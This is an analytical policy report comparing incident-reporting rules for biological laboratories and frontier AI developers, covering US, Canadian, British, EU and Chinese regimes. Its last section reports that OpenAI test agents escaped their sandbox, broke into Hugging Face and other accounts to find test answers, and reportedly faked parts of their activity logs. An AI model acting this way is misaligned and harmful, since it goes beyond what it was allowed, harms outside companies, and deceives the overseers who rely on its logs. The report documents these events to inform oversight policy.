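More sensitive monitors would not fully solve the problem, because 11.0% of the AI incidents were already false alarms, compared with 3.8% elsewhere. Most of the serious incidents that the team classified were slow performance or failed deployments, so the study provides little evidence about how companies detect dangerous behaviour. The 38.3% figure also does not measure what Microsoft missed, because the records would not include incidents that neither people nor monitors noticed.

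Gomez and colleagues argue for mandatory reporting because developers usually see AI hazards first and have the least incentive to report them. But a duty to report known events can also give a company a reason not to look for them. A law would need to require monitoring as well, or extend the duty to more people. Australia's aviation rules give the duty to nine groups, including crew, air traffic controllers, maintenance engineers and ground staff such as baggage handlers. Anyone in these groups must report an event they know about unless they reasonably believe someone else has reported it or soon will. For AI, the equivalent groups might include the business that uses an agent, the cloud company that hosts it and the outside testers who evaluate it.

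### One fault in many copies

Copies of an AI model share their faults, so a failure in one copy is evidence about every other copy in similar conditions, whereas two pilots may make the same mistake for different reasons. Combining reports of separate events is therefore important, even when the people who experienced them see no connection.

If a new version of a coding agent deletes its user's backups about once in every 10,000 sessions, and 300 companies each use it for 100 sessions, they should expect about three deletions between them. The chance that at least one company will see two or more is only about 1.5%. Each affected company would probably treat its own case as a fluke. If companies had to report a failure only after seeing it twice, the fault would almost certainly go unreported.

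These three events should be reported as one incident. As with a misconfigured test, the report should cover the fault and give the number of events, the number of businesses affected and, if possible, the number of sessions. Three separate reports would make one fault look like several, while a single report without the other figures would hide the fault's scale. The severity threshold should apply to the combined harm, since otherwise a developer could stay below it as long as no single customer lost too much.

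The European finance rules require companies to combine related computer incidents with the same root cause. Gomez and colleagues propose the same for AI, with three kinds of shared cause: a technical fault, a capability of the model, and the context in which people use it. But nobody may know the root cause when the first reports arrive. A regulator could group events provisionally if they involve the same model version and similar behaviour, then split the group if an investigation finds different causes. It should keep the original records, because an early mistake in grouping could otherwise hide a separate fault.

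Grouping by model version would still miss a weakness shared by different developers' models. Only a body that receives reports from several developers could find that pattern. Some patterns will not appear in any developer's data. For example, Gomez and colleagues note that intelligence analysts, journalists and independent auditors, rather than AI companies' own records, exposed one group of Russian influence campaigns in their sample.

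### Harm that builds up without an event

Some harm has no clear beginning or end. Gomez and colleagues use the term "standing conditions" for continuing, mostly mild harm across a large population, such as psychological harm from chatbots. A trigger designed for separate events works badly for this kind of harm. It would always apply if the existence of the harm were enough to require a report, but it might never apply if it required one severe event.

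One proposal borrows a method from finance. Banks expect some fraud, monitor their losses and escalate when the losses exceed a set tolerance. An AI developer would monitor a type of harm and report an abnormal change in its rate, severity or distribution. However, a high but steady level of harm could continue for years without triggering a report. A tolerance should therefore also include a ceiling, and someone other than the developer should set it.

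Developers would first need to agree on what they are measuring. Gomez and colleagues cite OpenAI's estimate that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* cites OpenAI's figure of 0.15% for explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent alone. The first group includes the second and so cannot be smaller, which means that at least one of these descriptions is wrong or the two measures differ. A tolerance of 0.1% would be exceeded under the second figure but not the first.

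Even with agreed categories, the total number of failures and the failure rate can move in opposite directions. The classification framework estimates that US users sought support from AI systems over suicidal thoughts or self-harm in about 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. It estimates that the systems encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, in 2.4 million of these conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. The number of harmful conversations rose by two-thirds, while their share fell from 60% to about 33%. This change would have required a report if the trigger were an increase in the total, but not if it were an increase in the rate.

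A health authority planning crisis services needs the total, because it reflects how many people may need help, while a regulator deciding whether a developer's safeguards have improved needs the rate. These estimates are rough, since they apply OpenAI's figures to every company's chatbots. With error included, the framework gave a 59% probability that use had risen while harm per conversation had fallen, and a 10% probability that harm per conversation had risen. The remaining 32% covered cases too close to classify.

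Reports of individual events would have revealed very little of this. After removing duplicates and general stories, the framework's researchers found one individual case in the OECD's monitor for 2024 and three for 2025. For standing conditions, regular figures from developers are more useful than incident reports if the figures are frequent enough. The researchers assumed that the share of harmful replies was about 60% until July 2025 and 8% from October, a drop that cannot be seen in the annual figure of 33%. An equally sharp rise could be missed in the same way.

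## Reporting duties in biological laboratories

Laboratories that handle dangerous microbes must often follow several reporting rules. Most of these rules require a report when a microbe has, or may have, reached a person or escaped containment. But they cover different microbes and different laboratories, so an accident that requires an immediate report in one laboratory may not require any report in another.

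### The rules in force

In the United States, the NIH Guidelines cover research with recombinant or synthetic nucleic acids at institutions that NIH supports. According to NIH's *FAQs on Incident Reporting*, an institution has 30 days to report significant problems, violations of the Guidelines, and significant accidents or illnesses connected with the research. At biosafety level 2, it must immediately report any overt exposure, meaning one that clearly happened, such as a needle going through a glove and into a finger. At levels 3 and 4, it must also immediately report potential exposures, such as when a technician drops a flask and may have breathed in the droplets.

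The institution, its biosafety committee, its biological safety officer and the scientist in charge share the duty to report, though a single report is generally enough. NIH staff then judge whether the institution responded adequately, and can ask it to do more. Minor spills of low-risk microbes generally need no report if staff cleaned them up properly and nothing escaped containment.

A second US programme covers select agents, the microbes and toxins, such as anthrax bacteria, that officials consider a severe threat to people, animals or plants. GAO's *Biological Laboratories* (2010), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, describes three events that laboratories must report: theft, loss and release. A laboratory that discovers a theft or loss must immediately notify law enforcement and one of the two agencies that run the programme, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention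 (CDC) or the agriculture department's animal and plant health service. If it discovers a release, it must notify the agency.

US select agent rules and NIH rules can treat the same spill differently. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, a spill at level 3 is not reportable as a select agent release if it happened inside a safety cabinet or the worker was wearing protective equipment that included a powered respirator. NIH requires a report even in these cases if the microbe contains recombinant DNA. The Bulletin finds the select agent rule more reasonable. That rule limits reports to events with a real chance of infection, but it also leaves the agencies without a record of how often only a respirator protected a worker from the microbe.

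Canada has one national scheme, which covers laboratories based on the microbes they handle, not who funds them. *Surveillance of laboratory exposures to human pathogens and toxins, Canada, 2022* defines an exposure incident as one that led to a suspected or confirmed laboratory-acquired infection, or could have led to an infection or poisoning, so some near misses count. Non-exposure incidents include the inadvertent possession, production or release of a pathogen, a theft or loss, and a delivery of certain high-security microbes that is more than 24 hours late. The laboratory must inform the government without delay and complete a standard online form, which officials check for accuracy.

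Canadian inspectors also compare each laboratory's internal incident records with the reports it sent, according to *Canadian laboratory incidents with human pathogens and toxins*, an overview of the years 2016 to 2022. This should reveal incidents that a laboratory recorded but did not report. It cannot reveal unrecorded incidents, and the scheme's staff have not been able to establish how common those are.

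Britain's Genetically Modified Organisms (Contained Use) Regulations 2014 require users to inform the Health and Safety Executive, the workplace safety regulator, "forthwith" of an accident, meaning a significant and unintended release that presents an immediate or delayed hazard to people or the environment. The user must describe the circumstances, the organism, the quantity and the emergency measures. A general workplace rule also requires employers to report any event that caused, or could have caused, the escape of a microbe likely to make people severely ill. *State-of-the-Art in Biosafety and Biosecurity in European Countries* listed the United Kingdom among a dozen countries with accident reporting in national law, but found no uniform mechanism across Europe.

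### Who falls outside

American reporting rules have gaps. For example, a technician in a level 3 laboratory might prick a finger with a needle containing live tuberculosis bacteria. If this happens at an American university and the bacteria are genetically altered, the university must report it to NIH immediately. If the bacteria are unaltered, the NIH Guidelines do not apply, and neither does the select agent programme, because tuberculosis is not on its list. A private company with no NIH funding would not have to report the accident under either programme, even if the bacteria were altered. A Canadian laboratory would have to report it in all these cases. American doctors would have to notify the local health department if the technician developed tuberculosis, but that could be months later.

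Gillum, Vogel and Moritz (2021) report in *Reporting all biosafety errors could improve labs worldwide* that private, corporate and community laboratories (where amateurs do "DIY" biology) have fewer duties in the United States, but that many have adopted safety practices of their own. An amateur who puts a harmless glowing protein into yeast poses little danger, so light rules for such work make sense. Exempting a company that handles the same pathogens as a university is harder to justify, since the infection risk to its staff and neighbours does not depend on who funds the research.

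The gaps can be larger outside North America and Europe. *The hidden scale of laboratory accidents* (2023), from the London policy institute Chatham House, notes that many countries have no reporting requirements. The International Health Regulations may still require a government to notify the WHO of an outbreak, but only after an accident has become a public health event.

### Changes since May 2025

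In May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order on the safety and security of biological research. It suspended federal funding for experiments that might make a microbe dangerous in new ways, and it ordered a replacement for the existing oversight policy. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* notes that universities had already prepared for a different policy, written in 2024 and due to take effect on 6 May 2025.

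The replacement, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), came out on 20 July 2026. It bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", defined by seven outcomes that include making a microbe more harmful or more transmissible, changing which species it infects, and weakening the effect of a vaccine against it. To meet the definition, the research must also be capable of causing significant harm to society.

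The policy also requires scientists to report results they did not plan. If at any time federally funded work may meet the definition, the lead scientist must stop it immediately and notify the funding agency and two bodies or officials at the institution within 24 hours. Both the scientist and the institution can lose their current federal funding and be barred from more for up to five years for failure "to recognize and report" such research. The mousepox result would probably have triggered this duty, because the altered virus killed vaccinated mice.

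The new test specifies no measurement, unlike the limit in EcoHealth's grant. A virologist whose altered virus grows four times faster than expected has to judge whether it could seriously harm society. The policy describes its approach as based on risk rather than lists, so experts will disagree about borderline results. The heavy penalty gives an uncertain scientist a reason to report, but it may also discourage scientists from running the extra experiment that would show whether a strange result is dangerous, because it covers failing to recognise a danger as well as failing to report one. A milder rule for honest misjudgements would reduce that risk.

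Privately funded research remains largely outside the policy. The government states that stopping all such work would need new legislation. It "strongly" encourages institutions without federal funding to adopt similar procedures but does not require them to. Institutions that receive federal life sciences money must report once a year on relevant work funded by other sources. The select agent rules are unchanged. On 28 July, NIH told scientists in *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) that projects it had already flagged would stay on hold until it set its own requirements. Agencies had until 17 November to issue guidance to institutions.

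NIH has also been reviewing its Guidelines since September 2025. It released a draft replacement in August 2026, in NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026). The main changes to reporting, based on the draft and on a comparison that NIH (2026) published with it, are these:

| | Guidelines in force | Draft policy |
|---|---|---|
| Research covered | Work with recombinant or synthetic nucleic acids | Also natural microbes that cause human disease, toxins and prions (infectious proteins); modified plants drop out |
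| First notice to NIH | Immediate for overt exposures at level 2 and overt or potential exposures at levels 3 and 4 | Within 24 hours for every incident that NIH must hear about |
| Full report | 30 days for significant problems | No later than 30 days |
| Accidents at level 2 | Overt exposures | Exposures that need treatment specific to the microbe, beyond first aid |
| Accidents at levels 3 and 4 | Overt or potential exposures | Any incident, including an equipment failure when the backup worked |
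| Public access | On request, under freedom of information law | The institution posts every report on its website |

The draft would cover all research of these kinds at an institution with any NIH funding, whoever paid for the research. The university in the tuberculosis example would therefore have to report a needle prick with unaltered bacteria, which would close one gap. The company without NIH funding would still have no duty to report one.

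At levels 3 and 4, the draft is stricter than the American nuclear rules, which exempt single failures covered by a backup. The stricter rule suits laboratories, because a failed fan can reveal poor maintenance even if a second fan kept the air flowing safely. At level 2, however, the wording could let some accidents go unreported. If a needle prick involves a microbe with no specific treatment, doctors may have nothing to give beyond first aid. The institution would then have to report the accident only if it considered it a "potential" infection, a term the draft does not define. A better test would be whether the microbe could have entered the body.

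In slides from June, NIH (2026) said it planned to publish a final policy in the autumn. The comment period ran until 19 October, and under the draft, the policy would take effect six months after the final version is published. The existing Guidelines will therefore apply until at least April 2027.

### Live anthrax in shipments of dead anthrax

In May 2015 a private laboratory in Maryland grew live anthrax from a sample that was supposed to be dead. The sample came from Dugway Proving Ground, a US Army site in Utah, which had been sending such material to other laboratories for about a decade for uses such as testing detection equipment. Dugway's staff had tried to kill the spores with gamma radiation, then cultured a small part of each batch to check that nothing grew. Some spores survived, and the shipments reached laboratories in several countries. Gillum and colleagues report that people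 received medical care as a precaution and nobody fell ill.

A rule that relies on someone noticing an exposure would have been useless here until the Maryland laboratory made its discovery. Nobody at Dugway spilled anything or pricked a finger. The scientists who received the material had no reason to report an exposure, because they believed the spores were dead. Many of them would have taken fewer precautions than with live anthrax, so the error also increased the danger.

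The final check was weaker than it may have seemed. Suppose a laboratory cultures 5% of a batch that still contains ten live spores, spread at random. Each spore has a 95% chance of being in the untested part, so the chance that the test misses all ten is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. With 50 live spores, the chance is still about 8%. A laboratory that tests many batches this way will sooner or later ship live spores with a negative test result.

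Growth in any material that a laboratory has certified as dead should trigger a report. The select agent regulations have included a version of this rule since 2017. If a laboratory learns that its inactivation method failed after the material has moved elsewhere, the responsible official must report the failure immediately, whether or not anyone may have been infected. Canada's rule on "inadvertent possession" would also apply to a laboratory that found live anthrax in a delivery of supposedly dead material. The draft report form from NIH (2026) lists failed inactivation as a type of incident, but the draft policy does not require a report for that reason alone. The incident would have to qualify in some other way, for example by happening at biosafety level 3.

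Even a good reporting trigger works only if someone tests the material. Dugway's own checks had passed the sample, and the failure was found only because a recipient tested it again. Recipients should culture a share of what they receive and report any growth to the sender, the regulator and everyone else who received the same batch.

A similar failure had already come to light in June 2014, when the CDC discovered that one of its laboratories had passed on anthrax that staff had not reliably killed, possibly exposing dozens of employees. The methods differed, but staff at both laboratories assumed that a routine procedure had worked. A shared database could not have guaranteed that Dugway would act on the CDC's mistake, but it would have given other laboratories a reason to retest their stocks.

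### What reviews and surveys have found

Chatham House's comment accompanied a worldwide review of laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes reported from 2000 to 2021. *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories*, a later review, gives the totals as 309 incidents involving 51 pathogens, with eight deaths. Three-quarters of the escapes involved microbes in risk group 3, the second most dangerous of four groups.

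Procedural errors accounted for 69.3% of the incidents' known causes, according to Chatham House, which calls these errors avoidable. They include poor training and the wrong choice of protective equipment, which are often failures of management. The label "human error" can also mean that an investigator stopped looking for causes too soon. In Boston University's *BU Agent Incident Reporting Summary January to March 2021* (2021), for example, a researcher pricked a finger while using an insulin syringe to break up a pellet of material. The stated root cause was "not being conscientious", and the remedy was retraining and a reminder to work carefully. The investigator might have found a more useful cause by asking whether the task needed a sharp needle.

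The review's total is also very small, at about 14 incidents a year worldwide. *Laboratory-acquired infections in Canada from 2016 to 2021* (El Jaouhari, Striha and colleagues, 2022) describes nine infections in six years in Canada alone, or 1.5 a year, which is about a tenth of the review's worldwide figure. Canada has about half of one per cent of the world's people. Even allowing for its many laboratories, it is unlikely to have had a tenth of the world's laboratory-acquired infections, so most of these infections probably never appeared in a journal.

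Manheim's *Results of a 2020 Survey on Reporting Requirements and Practices* is based on 60 usable replies from biosafety officers on the mailing list of ABSA International, a professional association for biosafety. Of these officers, 97% oversaw laboratories that required staff to report exposure to at least some pathogens, but 63% said the reports did not usually leave the institution. Among the 41 officers responsible for biosafety level 3 laboratories, only 14 said that exposure reports went to a national agency, and 12 said that they went to a state or local one.

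The officers thought that most workers understood why reporting mattered for their own safety. Yet 49 of the 60 also said that workers had significant reasons not to report. They could choose more than one:

| Reason not to report | Officers who chose it, out of 49 |
|---|---|
| Loss of funding | 29 |
| Loss of a job | 25 |
| Complexity and difficulty of reporting | 25 |
| Social pressure | 24 |

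Reporting was weaker for near misses than for exposures. Only two officers said the law required a record of near misses. One officer estimated that staff at their institution reported far fewer than 5% of near misses, but perhaps more than 95% of those involving the most dangerous pathogens. This is one person's guess, but if it is roughly right, underreporting is less of a problem in high-risk laboratories than in ordinary ones, where most people work.

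Manheim puts the response rate at about 8.7%, and nearly all the officers who named a country were in the United States. Laboratories with lax policies probably have fewer officers who answer surveys about safety, so actual reporting may be worse than the survey suggests. Some respondents may also have misread the questions. More than half said elsewhere that reports were shared more broadly, which fits poorly with the 63% figure. The survey is therefore good evidence that many reports stay inside institutions, but not of the exact share.

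*Evaluation of underreporting occupational accidents among workers who handle laboratory animals* measured under-reporting at Fiocruz, a Brazilian public health institute, by comparing workers' questionnaire answers with official accident reports. The workers described 29 accidents, 13 of which (44.8%) had no official report. None of the five scratches had been officially reported, but both splashes of biological material onto the eyes, nose or mouth had. The workers seem to have judged for themselves which accidents mattered. Their judgement was sensible on average, but an animal scratch can also transmit an infection.

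*A Laboratory Critical Incident and Error Reporting System for Experimental Biomedicine* (Dirnagl, Przesdzing and colleagues, 2016) describes how a Berlin neuroscience department of about 100 students, researchers and technicians tried to remove the fear of reporting errors. The department first put up printed report forms, but received only a few completed ones. Staff said that the forms did not protect their anonymity and that they feared punishment. The department then built an anonymous online system. A reviewer grades each report, a group discusses it at a monthly meeting, and the whole department hears about the error and the remedy.

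The new system brought in one or two reports a month. At first, about half the reporters asked to keep their accounts within the quality team, but later all of them agreed to wider sharing. Every report led to some preventive action, such as clearer labels on chemicals. Handling each report took about 40 minutes, or 8 to 16 hours a year in total.

The trial shows that staff will use such a system and that it costs little. It is unknown whether the system prevented accidents, because the department had no comparison group. The researchers had also designed the software they were judging, and they acknowledge that its effect is hard to quantify. One or two reports a month from 100 people is also low for a place where, as the researchers write, errors and mishaps happen frequently. Many of the reports concerned mislabelled solutions or lost data, so the results may not apply to accidents with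 deadly viruses, where a reporter has more to fear.

### Why more reports need not mean more accidents

A country's recorded count of laboratory accidents depends on how many happen, how many of them people notice, and how many of those they report. If one country has 1,000 accidents a year and reports 60% of them, and another has 2,000 and reports 10%, the first will have 600 on record and the second 200. The first will look three times as dangerous although it has half as many accidents.

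The definition of a reportable accident can change the count even more. According to *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses*, American laboratories sent the CDC 639 reports of releases from 2004 to 2010. Eleven involved infections, none of which were fatal or spread to anyone else. A country that had identical accidents but recorded only infections would count 11, making American laboratories look 58 times as dangerous.

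An anonymous survey in Belgium covering 2007 to 2012 found many events that were not publicly known. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* cites an estimate, extrapolated from that survey, of about 1,000 possible events a year in this small country. The estimate includes clinical laboratories and minor events, so it is not comparable with the 309 published incidents. But it suggests that a record of zero events is hard to believe for any country with busy laboratories.

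Comparing rates instead would require a denominator. Ritterson and Casagrande (2017) write in *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed To Reduce Risk* that the United States did not know how many high-containment laboratories it had. A count of laboratories would not be enough, since one may run experiments every day and another once a month. The best denominator would be the number of hours worked or procedures performed with a given microbe, which few laboratories report.

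A rise in reports may be good news if the number of serious accidents stays level, because it suggests that people are reporting smaller problems. Inspectors and anonymous surveys can help check this. Without such checks, ranking countries and institutions by reported laboratory accidents would mostly penalise those that are most open about them.

### A national no-fault system

Experts have proposed a national reporting system for American laboratories since at least 2009, when bills in both houses of Congress would have created one. In a 2010 report, GAO drew on aviation, nuclear power and health care to recommend how such a system should work. It said any worker should be able to report hazards and minor incidents as well as accidents, voluntarily and in their own words, by post or online. It also recommended strong confidentiality, the removal of identifying details, and a central body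 to share the lessons.

GAO also suggested changing the existing system for select agents by lowering the reporting threshold, which could reveal the precursors of accidents, and offering limited immunity, which could encourage people to report. The agriculture department accepted all three of GAO's formal recommendations for that system, but the health department, which includes the CDC, rejected two and accepted the third only in part.

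GAO's best example of what such a system might achieve involves meningococcus, a bacterium that causes meningitis. Two American microbiologists died in 2000 after catching it at work. Investigators then looked for similar cases and found 14 previously unreported infections, eight of them fatal. A hospital laboratory with a single case could not have seen this pattern on its own. GAO argues that earlier reports might have prevented the two deaths, which seems plausible because a laboratory that knew of eight deaths could have moved the work into a safety cabinet.

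A database would also fill gaps in risk assessment. Ritterson and Casagrande's firm assessed the risks of gain-of-function research for NIH but could not calculate the absolute risk of an accident because the data did not exist. They borrowed rates of human error mainly from aerospace and nuclear power. They estimated that a person was about 30 times as likely to respond wrongly to the alarm for a failed exhaust fan as the fan was to fail. If that ratio holds in laboratories, spending on better alarms and training would do more good than spending on better fans, but only laboratory data can confirm it. *Trust, but Verify* notes that reports could also show which existing rules add costs but little safety, so that regulators could drop them.

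The drawbacks of reporting fall mainly on those who report. Ritterson and Casagrande found that institutions feared being "penalized as unsafe" for reporting too much, and that some were reluctant to share information after a newspaper published a series on laboratory accidents. Gillum and colleagues add fears of misinformation, of reprisals by a disgruntled employee or a competitor, and of attention from hostile governments. Embarrassment is a poor reason to withhold a safety lesson from other laboratories, but a report that identifies the freezer where a laboratory keeps a dangerous virus could help someone steal it.

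NIH's draft form is meant to limit the security problem. Reporters must leave out building names, room numbers and the names of everyone involved except the lead scientist. They can also redact details that would endanger security, but not the microbe's name if it is already public. This is a reasonable compromise, since a thief could find most of the same information in the laboratory's published papers. But posting every report under the institution's name does little to reduce stigma. A university that records even minor accidents will have the longest list on its website, and neighbours may not know that a long list can result from careful reporting.

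The work of handling near-miss reports looks manageable. The United States had 1,362 level 3 laboratories in 2008. If each sent one report a month and each report took 40 minutes to handle, as in Berlin, the total would be about 10,900 hours a year, or the work of roughly six people. Central analysts would need longer than colleagues who know the laboratory, but even several times that effort would cost little compared with the research. Ritterson and Casagrande proposed $5 million a year for biosafety research and tracking, about a tenth of one per cent of the budget of NIH's infectious disease institute.

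On balance, a central system is worthwhile, provided that it handles two kinds of report separately. Laboratories should be required to report infections, releases and likely exposures to a regulator, because other people may be in danger. Near misses should go to a body that cannot punish anyone, as they do in aviation. Gillum and colleagues likewise favour a neutral third party.

The draft NIH policy moves in this direction. It would create a National Biosafety Data and Safety Analysis Center to collect voluntary, confidential reports of near misses and procedural problems, remove identifying details and look for patterns. NIH could not use these reports for enforcement or funding decisions. But the draft invites reports from institutions and does not mention individual workers. A technician whose employer would rather keep quiet might have nowhere to report a problem, even though fear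 of employers is among the main reasons workers stay silent. GAO's version is better because it is open to all workers.

The protection also has an exception that could defeat its purpose: it does not apply if the incident led to an infection or a release into the environment. Someone who reports a torn glove cannot know whether a colleague will later develop a fever, so they cannot be sure when reporting that the protection will last. NIH could guarantee that it will never use a voluntary report against the people who sent it, and still act on infections and releases through the separate mandatory report.

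## Reporting duties for AI developers

Reporting rules for laboratories developed over decades, but most of those for AI developers took effect in August 2025 or later, and two of the main ones start only in January 2027. The AI rules had their first serious test in July 2026, when AI agents belonging to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, broke into another company's systems. California officials concluded that the state's law did not require a report. OpenAI notified the European Union, but lawyers disagree about whether it had to.

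### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. It covers anyone who trains a general-purpose AI model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a threshold that only the largest models reach. These "frontier developers" must report four kinds of critical safety incident, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the law, sets out in full:

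- theft of weights: someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or removes them, and death or bodily injury results;
- catastrophe: a catastrophic risk turns into actual harm;
- loss of control: the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- deception: a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

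A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as theft without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

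The developer must notify the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering an incident. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report need only include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a brief description and whether the incident was connected with the developer's internal use of the model.

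The law doesn't require developers to report some alarming events, because most of the categories apply only when there is harm. If spies stole the weights of the world's most capable model, the developer would have no duty under SB 53 to tell California until someone was hurt as a result, which might be a year after the theft.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) use the same four-part definition. Both take effect on 1 January 2027 and shorten the reporting deadline from 15 days to 72 hours. The 72 hours start as soon as the developer knows enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, so a developer cannot gain time by delaying its conclusion. Illinois delays its requirements for safety frameworks and independent audits until 2028, as Davis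 Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains, but the Act does not delay incident reporting.

In New York, a large developer (one with more than $500 million in annual revenue) faces a penalty of up to $1 million for failing to report an incident, and up to $3 million for each later violation. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report, but the penalty clause does not mention them. A well-funded start-up with little revenue could therefore train a very large model and ignore the duty without facing these penalties.

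### The European Union and China

The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of these outcomes:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

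These resemble the harms in the OECD's definition of an AI incident, but the Act sets a higher threshold for most of them. The Act has no equivalent of the OECD's "hazard", so it does not cover events that could have caused harm but did not.

Two articles of the Act use the definition. One of them, Article 55, covers companies that provide general-purpose models "with systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, belongs in this category. Since August 2025, these companies have had to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models.

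The Act does not specify how many days developers have to file these reports, but a voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, does. Signatories send a first report within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten days for a death and 15 days for other serious harm. Each period starts when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement.

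Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to report serious incidents to national authorities within 15 days, or sooner for deaths and disrupted infrastructure. The Commission published draft guidance on serious incidents in September 2025, according to DLA Piper (2025). Two months later, the Commission proposed postponing the Act's main requirements for high-risk systems, until December 2027 for many of them. Article 73 matters little to the cases in this section because none involved a system in a high-risk category.

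Until August 2026 the AI Office could do little about a company that failed to report. It can now request documents, examine models, require corrective measures and, in serious cases, ask a company to withdraw a model, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The office prefers to start with informal talks, which it calls "technical compliance dialogues".

China relies on broader rules. Since November 2025, companies that run computer networks there have had to report serious cybersecurity incidents. Most companies have four hours to report, and operators of critical infrastructure have one. Rules from 2023 also require providers of public generative AI services to report illegal content they find on their services and illegal uses by customers. Neither set of rules would be likely to require a report about an agent that disobeyed its developer without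 damaging a network or breaking the law.

Most countries have less than this. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, assessed 24 countries for the World Internet Conference, an organisation based in China. At most seven countries (fewer than 30%) had fairly stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses.

### Federal demands in the United States

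No federal law requires AI developers in general to report dangerous behaviour by their models. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) lists the older rules that may apply. A publicly traded company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. All 50 states require notice when a breach exposes certain personal data. Neither rule depends much on how dangerous an incident is, so they may not cover a serious safety incident, such as an agent escaping its sandbox, if no personal data is stolen and the incident is not material to investors.

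In October 2026, the White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). The task force then put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a process for reporting breaches, hacks and other incidents. The same month, NIST, NSA and CISA published practices that offer channels for sharing control incidents and near misses, but following them is voluntary.

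The demand to report immediately sets the shortest possible deadline, but it is hard to comply with or enforce because no statute backs it and it doesn't specify which events developers must report. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that at the end of November, companies were still deciding for themselves how, when and what to report.

The FRONTIER Act, a bill that Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced in Congress on 23 July 2026 with four cosponsors from both parties, would create a binding duty to report. It uses California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations and sets a deadline of 72 hours, but drops the requirement of harm for three of its four kinds of critical safety incident. Developers would have to report any unauthorised access to model weights, any loss of control of a model, and any deception that a model uses to get around its developer's controls,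 except in tests designed to provoke such deception. Reports would go to a new under secretary in the Commerce Department.

The bill would also override the incident reporting rules in California, New York and Illinois. The override does not depend on the new federal duties, so if a court struck down those duties, developers could be left with no reporting rule. Adding a sentence that makes the override depend on the duties would prevent this. Congress had not passed the bill by the end of November, and if it does not pass it before its term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

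| Rule | Who must report | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | In force |
| New York, RAISE Act | The same, if the model has a link with New York | 72 hours; 24 hours if imminent | Starts 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | The same as California | 72 hours; 24 hours if imminent | Starts 1 January 2027 |
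| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code | In force |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | 2 to 15 days | Tied to rules that the Commission proposed to postpone |
| White House demand | AI developers | "Immediately" | No statute; officials are designing a process |
| FRONTIER Act | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations | 72 hours | A bill |

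### The breach of Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets for download, announced that an AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI disclosed that the attack came from its agents, which ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model.

KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes a test of how well OpenAI's models could hack. The company had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from carrying out cyberattacks, and had confined the models to a sandbox whose only route to the open internet was through one internal service. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, reasoning that it might hold the answers to the test. OpenAI had told them to hack, but not to leave the sandbox or attack a real company.

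Hugging Face later recovered records of about 17,600 actions by the agents between 9 and 13 July, according to Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure*. Most of the agents' attempts failed, but they gained administrative access to internal systems and reached some of the company's source code. Hugging Face found no evidence that they had altered its public models and data sets. Lowenstein Sandler's *What the latest disclosure means for organizations deploying AI agents* reports that the agents also got into four accounts at four other online services.

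The San Francisco news site Mission Local reports that about 700 agents joined the attack. It also reports that OpenAI had noticed irregular activity as early as May, and that outside investigators found the agents had faked parts of their activity logs. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI connected it with the tests.

### The breach under state law

By the federal agencies' definition, this was plainly a control incident. Whether it was a critical safety incident in California is much less clear.

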